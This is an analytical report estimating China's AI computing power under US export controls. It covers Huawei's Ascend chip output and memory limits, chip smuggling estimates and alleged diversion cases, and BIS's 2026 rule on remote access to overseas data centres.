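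Estimates of the number of wafers differ widely. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources of the newspaper *Nikkei* who put the whole country's output at under 20,000 in February 2026.

The yields in the table can be used to test whether this matters. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, the 950s need about 4,500 wafers a month and the 910Cs another 6,400, assuming SMIC makes all the 910C dies. The higher estimate of capacity easily covers this total of about 11,000. The lower one would leave fewer than 9,000 wafers a month for all of China's advanced phone processors and rival AI chips, so processors could become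 scarce soon after the memory shortage ends.

New production lines also take months to yield finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A line that opens in June may contribute nothing to that year's supply.

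### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips is the most useful available because it tracks each source of memory separately. The last column breaks down its total of 880,000 H100-equivalents by source.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Samsung HBM that Huawei had stored, and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
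| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43 percent of the computing power depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiled part of that HBM to run out during 2026. Another 43 percent comes from the 950PR, which uses no HBM. It moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second between memory and processor, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells it for the stage when a model processes a user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

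The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Huawei had also told some customers to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

Prices are a good check on any such estimate, because plentiful substitutes should get cheaper. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic for the money. At the September price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. *Huawei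 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei also put off selling its AI chips abroad that month because it could not meet demand at home. These are signs of a severe shortage, though they also reflect how fast Chinese demand has grown.

Other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's total, bringing domestic output to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Adding up company targets would give the wrong figure because the companies rely on some of the same supplies. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it needs HBM and, as Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes, the same SMIC wafers as Huawei.

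### Discounts for software and networks

TPP measures what a chip could do if it never had to wait. Actual chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and an assessor can allow for this by comparing the fraction of peak speed that each kind of system reaches:

useful computing power = peak computing power × (target's utilisation ÷ Nvidia's utilisation)

If Ascend systems ran at 30 percent of their peak and Nvidia systems at 40 percent, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 660,000 H100s. These percentages are illustrative, because Huawei hasn't published enough about its large systems for outsiders to calculate the real ones.

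The discount could be large. In measurements that Epoch AI cites, changing the software that serves the model on one Nvidia rack raised output per chip almost fivefold. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

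Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, but data crossing Huawei's system may have to pass through several shared links, so Huawei's system works best if programmers can keep related work on neighbouring chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that 300,000 Ascend 910Cs might be needed to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. This three-to-one ratio is close to the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, so it includes little or no allowance for software. RAND treats software and networking as an additional handicap, so an estimate that uses the ratio needs to account for them separately.

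### Why the estimates differ

Huawei's own plan for 2026, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, was to make about 600,000 910Cs. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that it also hoped to make up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Converting the main estimates to the same unit shows how far apart they are:

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Memory it assumes |
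|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, low case | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Huawei's plan for the 910C | 600,000 | 480,000 | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Chinese, stored and smuggled HBM, plus slower memory |
| Patel and colleagues, high case | over 5 million | over 4 million | Enough HBM for every die |

The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest, and both come from the same analysts. Almost the whole difference is memory.

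Some of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about China's chips is about what to compare them with. Sceptics usually choose Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power of its output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, which also makes Huawei's share just under 4 percent.

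Optimists about China's chip output point to its growth and to China's plans, but a target for wafers is weak evidence about finished AI chips. *Nikkei*'s sources said that China wanted to produce 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years. The bank UBS heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, according to Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US restrictions, which was plainly premature because Huawei is still so short of memory.

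The right comparison depends on the control's goal. In Epoch AI's most generous scenario for Huawei, the company produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. In that scenario, a control meant to keep the American lead would still be working, but one meant to deny China enough computing power for a particular military or surveillance use would probably have failed years earlier.

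Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). All the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would fill about three quarters of Colossus 2, or nearly eleven more data centres the size of Horinger.

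### Chips and memory already in stock

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power Chinese models require, was nearly the same. About 1 million H100-equivalents were rented abroad. The remaining 1.8 million were inside China, where a new export control can't remove them.

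Legal purchases from US firms make up about 460,000 of this, and the record of those purchases shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
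| AMD MI308X | Until April 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The H20s' figure in the last column is modest, but an H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Measured by bandwidth, these 1.5 million chips equal about 1.8 million H100s. For running trained models, they may be the most valuable chips China has ever legally bought.

An assessor should count stockpiled parts as well as chips. By late 2025 Huawei had obtained some 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Chinese firms had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the HBM control on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Those 7 million stacks could supply about 875,000 910Cs, more than Huawei's total Ascend output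 in 2025. If full compliance had been required immediately, Samsung would have lost one month of sales, and Huawei's memory shortage might have come a year earlier.

Chips the target already has weaken the effect of a new refusal. CFR considers a scenario in which the United States allows China to buy 3 million H200s in 2026, which have the same TPP as H100s. If officials refuse them all and China makes 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own, the denial share for that year's new chips is 1 − 1.1/4.1, or 73 percent. Adding the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in the country to both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction lowers the share to 51 percent.

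China might not have bought 3 million, however. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The newsletter AI Central explains that US rules required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told Chinese firms to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. If the target's government rejects chips to protect its own industry, C0 is smaller than demand suggests, and a refusal by Washington denies the target less than it appears to.

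### Suppliers in third countries

Chinese buyers have few other sources of finished AI chips. The leading designers are American, and designers elsewhere mostly rely on TSMC or Samsung, whose factories come under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Chinese buyers can more easily find other suppliers of machines and components.

Japanese toolmakers are the obvious alternative suppliers. Chinese firms stocked up on their machines before Japan's controls began, and many of these toolmakers still get well over 40 percent of their revenue from China. Subsystem makers are a less obvious source. VAT Group, in Switzerland, supplies parts that go inside chipmaking machines, and Switzerland has no matching control. A Chinese toolmaker that can't buy an American machine may still be able to buy the parts that are hardest to make.

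Machines for stacking chips could matter more by 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. It has begun with phone chips and plans to extend the method to its Ascend AI chips in 2030. Epoch AI found that US controls do not cover most of the bonding, alignment and polishing machines for this work. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter.

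An assessor can use this kind of evidence before a control exists. The product has few makers, Chinese purchases are rising, and the main use is still several years away. But if those purchases continue, China might already have all the machines it needs by the time a control is adopted in 2029. For now, Epoch AI expects existing controls on some etching and deposition tools to make it harder for Huawei to go beyond two layers.

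### Do controls speed up substitution?

Cremean confuses two supercomputers when she cites Sunway TaihuLight, a common example among people who think that controls backfire. The Intel chips that Washington blocked in 2015 were for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou. TaihuLight, in Wuxi, came from a separate programme whose earlier machine, Sunway BlueLight, already ran on Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer in June 2016, about fourteen months after news of the block. That is too little time to design a new processor and build 40,000 of them, so work on it must already have been well under way.

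Tianhe-2 is a better test. Its operators had hoped to upgrade it in about 2015, but the upgraded machine did not enter the world rankings until 2018, with Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's. The control seems to have delayed the project by two or three years and given the developers of a Chinese chip a customer they would not otherwise have had.

State funding also rose before the 2022 controls. China's main national chip fund, the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan, so roughly 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) of the third round might be a response to the controls. This estimate is uncertain because the United States had already cut off ZTE and restricted Huawei before the second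 round closed, which may have enlarged that round too.

Chinese chip output followed a similar pattern, rising from 109 billion chips in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025, according to Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*. That is growth of about 16 percent a year. Most of these chips are ordinary ones that the controls were never meant to stop.

Huawei's behaviour is harder to explain without the controls. It spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment before 2022, but by 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year and was the world's fourth-largest buyer. It would have had little reason to build its own factories if it could still order from TSMC.

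A researcher can separate the effect of a control from that of earlier plans by comparing technologies the control covers with similar ones it doesn't. If Chinese firms' sales of controlled and uncontrolled etching machines grew at the same rate until 2022, and then only sales of the controlled kind sped up, the control is the likely cause. Sales or working machines are better evidence than patents, because Chinese subsidies have long rewarded firms just for filing patents.

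Controls on chips also increase demand for China's own chips, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how much of that demand its manufacturers can meet. When Washington blocks Nvidia's chips, Chinese customers have to try Huawei's, report the faults and pay for the next version. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei on future designs. Investors expect demand to keep growing, and shares in China's AI chip supply chain jumped after the latest US restrictions, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Tool controls keep Huawei's suppliers from meeting all of that demand. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without them, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and could have become the second-largest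 maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC.

In the short run, the denial share depends little on how much Chinese output the controls caused. In the example of the 3 million H200s, if half of China's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would not exist without the controls, the denial share for new chips drops only from 73 to 69 percent. The danger is that chip controls will make Chinese production grow faster for years and that tool controls won't slow that growth.

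### DeepSeek and the gap between models

Critics of export controls say DeepSeek's r1 model, released in January 2025, proved that Chinese engineers could match American models without the best chips. Supporters say it proved very little, because DeepSeek had good chips. Its parent, High-Flyer, was a hedge fund that traded by algorithm, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that such firms often run their own data centres. DeepSeek reported training r1's base model on 2,048 H800 chips, which matched the H100 in arithmetic speed.

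The supporters are right about the hardware: a badly drawn threshold let those chips through, so the release is little evidence of how a control that keeps chips out would work. DeepSeek did use its chips unusually well, as the critics say, but shortage may not have been the reason. The cost of any given AI capability had been falling quickly for everyone, and a company that catches up with a months-old American model should expect to spend less than the model's developer did.

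DeepSeek's experience after the release is more informative. It had to limit access to its paid service, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. When it tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's later troubles support his claim, though he had a commercial interest in making it.

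Chinese models are nonetheless close behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

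A three-month gap does not show how much delay the controls caused. Without them, Chinese developers might have been level or ahead. These developers have also had rented and smuggled chips, and some have trained on the outputs of American models. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people or automated agents a country can serve at once, which is where RAND argues the American advantage in computing power matters most. The evidence from 2026 should discourage a regulator who wants to prevent China from having a model of a certain quality, but there is more reason to hope that controls can limit how widely China uses such a model.

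### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned that export controls would push China to make everything itself within fifteen years. A third of that time has passed. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The project officially aimed to make working chips by 2028, but people close to it thought 2030 was more realistic. Wennink could still be right, although the project is still far from having a factory full of reliable machines.

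Tudor Brown, a founder of the chip designer Arm and a former SMIC director, predicted a delay of two to five years. His prediction has been about right for AI chips. In 2019 Huawei launched the first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, with about twice the 16-bit speed of the Nvidia chip then on sale. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has half the speed of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei went from roughly level with Nvidia to about four years behind, probably mainly because it lost access to TSMC, though Nvidia's rapid progress accounts for some of the gap.

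Forecasts of production have been less accurate. Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI puts the number at about 800,000. Much of the difference came from TSMC dies and Samsung memory that Huawei already had, so a forecast based on Chinese factories alone was bound to be too low.

Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would supply 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it will supply 240,000. But Huawei's total will probably be about five times higher. Patel and colleagues knew that Huawei could use slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei designed the 950PR for the one stage of the work where slow memory does the least harm. Nvidia had taken a similar approach with the H20.

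Epoch AI now predicts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Its reasoning is sound, but it depends partly on Huawei's published schedule, which is already out of date. In September 2026, Huawei said that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). If the 960DT does twice the work of a 950DT but also needs twice the memory, launching it earlier won't increase the total computing power Huawei can produce while high-bandwidth memory remains scarce. If Huawei has found a way to use less memory per unit of computing power, the estimates for 2027 are too low.

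## Estimating smuggling and rented computing

China gets American-designed AI chips in two ways that a ban on sales does not stop. Smugglers bring chips into the country, and data centres elsewhere rent them remotely to Chinese customers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the two together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

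Leaving out smuggling and rented computing would badly distort an assessment. In the example of the 3 million refused H200s, the denial share for that year's new chips is 73 percent without them. It drops to 61 percent if smugglers bring in 480,000 H100-equivalents, the central estimate for 2025 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and to 49 percent if Chinese firms also rent 500,000 abroad.

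### When smuggling pays

A control creates a price gap, because buyers in the target country will pay extra for something they can't legally order. Let m be the premium they pay, k the smuggler's costs for brokers and shipping, and F the penalty, each as a fraction of the chip's legal price. If p is the chance that the authorities seize a shipment and punish the smuggler, smuggling pays as long as:

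(1 − p) × (m − k) > p × (1 + F)

The 1 on the right stands for the lost shipment. Smuggling stops paying when p reaches:

break-even chance = (m − k) / (1 + m − k + F)

The table assumes that costs are 10 percent of the legal price.

| Price in the target country | Break-even chance if the penalty is 3% of the shipment's value | Break-even chance if the penalty is twice its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the legal price | 28% | 12% |
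| 2 times | 47% | 23% |
| 6 times | 83% | 62% |

BIS fined GlobalFoundries about 3 percent of the shipment's value, while the highest civil penalty ECRA allows is roughly twice the value. The threat of prison means smugglers break even at a still lower chance of being caught, but only if the police can reach them.

Nobody can observe a black-market price before a rule exists, but the best legal substitute limits how high it can go. Nvidia's B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT does at its September 2026 price. A buyer who cared only about arithmetic could therefore pay about six times the B300's normal price before Huawei's card became the better deal.

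Actual prices have been far below that ceiling. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. In one alleged deal, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. Premiums this small suggest that many sellers were competing and that the authorities were stopping few shipments. Supply may have tightened since. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million, though growing demand could account for much of the increase.

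The likelihood of smuggling also depends on a product's size and value. An H100 costs roughly $25,000, so a few pallets of servers can be worth millions of dollars. An EUV lithography machine is worth far more, but it weighs about 180 tonnes and soon stops working without visits from ASML's engineers. An assessor can estimate that smuggling of such machines will be close to zero and concentrate on chips, memory and small parts.

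The more resellers there are, the more people have to be honest for an export control to work. Nvidia sells through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro and through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a reseller's actions unless they have "knowledge" that it plans to divert the chips. Nvidia and the server builders must follow up warning signs, but each extra sale between the factory and the user makes those signs harder to see.

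A transit country is weak if chips can arrive there without anyone asking whether the buyer could use them. An assessor can check this by comparing the country's chip imports with its data-centre capacity. Grunewald cites reports that OBON, a company in Bangkok, took delivery of servers worth roughly $2.5 billion or more, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power. Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Assessors can also look beyond Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also traced chips that Chinese universities had acquired.

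Smuggling can be forecast. In late 2023 CNAS judged that it was still fairly small but expected it to grow, and it did. Smugglers respond quickly to new rules. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to the *Financial Times*. The chip most in demand was the B200, which is much stronger than the H20. Some buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally had apparently turned to smuggled B200s, although the B200 was also new to the market that spring.

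### Three ways to count smuggled chips

CNAS published the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling in 2025. Grunewald and a colleague, Tim Fist, multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 sellers, some of whom described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time.

Epoch AI used the same method for 2024, with ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, or 118,000 chips in total. If those sellers handle 82 percent of the trade and buyers arrange the rest themselves, the total is 144,000. CNAS's own central estimate was 140,000, with a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many chips a typical seller sells, and the high figure for that is almost 60 times the low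 one.

Epoch AI also worked from the other end of the trade, adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The alleged cases for 2024 and 2025 come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 60 percent of these reached China, and the authorities and the press detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled into China is about 680,000. If they detect 10 percent, the total is 1.7 million, and if they detect 80 percent, it is 210,000.

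Epoch AI treats 25 percent as the most likely detection rate, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. These comparisons are weak because a tax office can at least examine a suspect's return. The total also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up almost 90 percent of the alleged computing power. Excluding Megaspeed lowers the total from 680,000 to about 410,000.

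The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates smuggling by tracking how many AI chips factories make and where they go, then looking for chips that never turn up in a known data centre. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the firm's model that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Only paying customers can see the full model, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

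*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives some supporting evidence from trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server first. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, so most of these servers must pass through other countries. Much of that trade is legal, because the customs category includes ordinary servers. The prices are more suspicious, because servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine full of AI chips. Selling the chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide these servers from Chinese customs.

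### Why the estimates differ

The SemiAnalysis figure is in gigawatts, so it has to be converted into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* in effect allows one kilowatt for each chip. A data centre also has to power cooling, networking and other equipment, which brings the total to roughly 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and 2 for a B200. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. That many B200s would have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power used by the chips, the number of chips would be much higher.

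| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis, converted | Up to late 2026 | 750,000–1.1 million | 1.1–1.7 million |

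The first three rows come from Epoch AI's comparison and show 90 percent ranges. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward to 2025 and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for half of its own estimate. Epoch AI's total is higher mostly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried newer chips.

The remaining gap with SemiAnalysis exists partly because its figure includes most of 2026. Trade data allow a rough check. Nanos and colleagues identify at least about $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents if all were B200s. Adding this to Epoch AI's total for the two previous years gives almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the bottom of the converted SemiAnalysis range.

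That agreement could still be luck. Some of the expensive servers may have been legal, since Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under licence. But Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which the Southeast Asian figures would miss. For chips smuggled by the end of 2025, an assessor could reasonably use 660,000 H100-equivalents, with 300,000 as the low case and 1.6 million as the high case, and start by adding another 500,000 for 2026.

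### Dummy servers and missing chips

Courts have confirmed very little of the alleged smuggling. Only one figure in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases comes from a plea deal, and it covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1 percent of the alleged computing power. The larger cases rest on indictments, leaks and physical evidence of varying quality.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server builder Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though the indictment specifically claims only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. A court has not yet tested these allegations.

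According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly got past inspectors by using non-working replicas of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers would have found nothing wrong. If the charges are true, a forecast should count only inspections in which inspectors switch the machines on.

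The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is more disputed. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

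Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Grunewald reports that Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Nvidia was also checking one of its biggest customers in the region, so an auditor with no stake in the sales would have been easier to believe.

Megaspeed's purchases should have raised questions long before the audit. When *New York Times* reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees. Grunewald notes that most of the alleged cases involve a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business seems to need. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, reportedly rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to Chinese financing filings that Moonshot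 disputes.

### Dies ordered through a front company

The TSMC case involved parts of chips instead of finished servers. The TSMC-made silicon that TechInsights found inside a Huawei AI chip is strong physical evidence that the dies reached Huawei. It is less certain that they went through the design company Sophgo, because that claim rests on press reports and Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but it can do that without proving an accusation in court.

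This leak may have been larger than all the server smuggling. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies, enough to make 910Cs with the computing power of almost 1.2 million H100s, though it could use them only as fast as it found memory for them. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips is 660,000 H100 equivalents. A server smuggler would need dozens of brokers to move as much computing power as Huawei got through a customer that convinced one factory.

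An assessor should look for the places where one successful lie would give a banned buyer the most computing power. For example, a foundry will fill an order for a million dies if it believes the customer. BIS's foundry rules of January 2025 made foundries harder to deceive, so an estimate for a new control should assume that Huawei will try another method.

### The rule on remote access

Renting computing has been easier than smuggling chips because it was usually legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

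BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts large rentals. It requires a licence to ship AI chips to any foreign data centre if the shipper knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there. A supply is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For the H100, that works out as:

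12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has the same TPP. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives its speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that includes operations on zeros, which the chip can skip. Halving the speed to exclude them and multiplying by 8 bits gives 15,832. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so its threshold is only 333 chips, or fewer than five full racks.

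A developer willing to wait could still train a model the size of DeepSeek's r1 while staying below the limit. DeepSeek trained r1's base model in a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. With 758 H100s, the same training would take about 2.7 times as long, or around five months. The limit would be a much greater obstacle to training the largest models of 2026.

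A company could try to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites would probably require such links, but a company could answer users' questions from separate sites because each answer needs few chips.

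Splitting the computing among unlinked data centres could not preserve the whole rental trade, though. Keeping 1 million H100-equivalents below the threshold would take about 1,320 such data centres. With 100, Chinese customers could keep fewer than 76,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8 percent of what they had.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products or videos to show people, is a bigger worry because the same chips can also train language models. BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat as other AI. But a Chinese company with a large shopping or video business could rent thousands of chips under the exemption, and BIS would have to find out what software ran on them.

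### Five more countries and the chips already abroad

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the suppliers meet reporting requirements. These requirements involve monthly filings, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

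This should make smuggling through the five countries more expensive, since each large order now needs BIS's approval. It will also push smugglers towards countries not on the list. Licences for the five countries may do little about re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues consider the largest single source of smuggled chips.

BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion, and says it may also put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The threats against companies are more believable because BIS can carry them out without starting a trade dispute with a government whose help it needs.

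Many of the relevant chips have already left the United States. The owner of an overseas data centre needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers. Owners already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is strong for a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so owners may challenge those claims.

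BIS's May guidance on the foreign offices of Chinese companies did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

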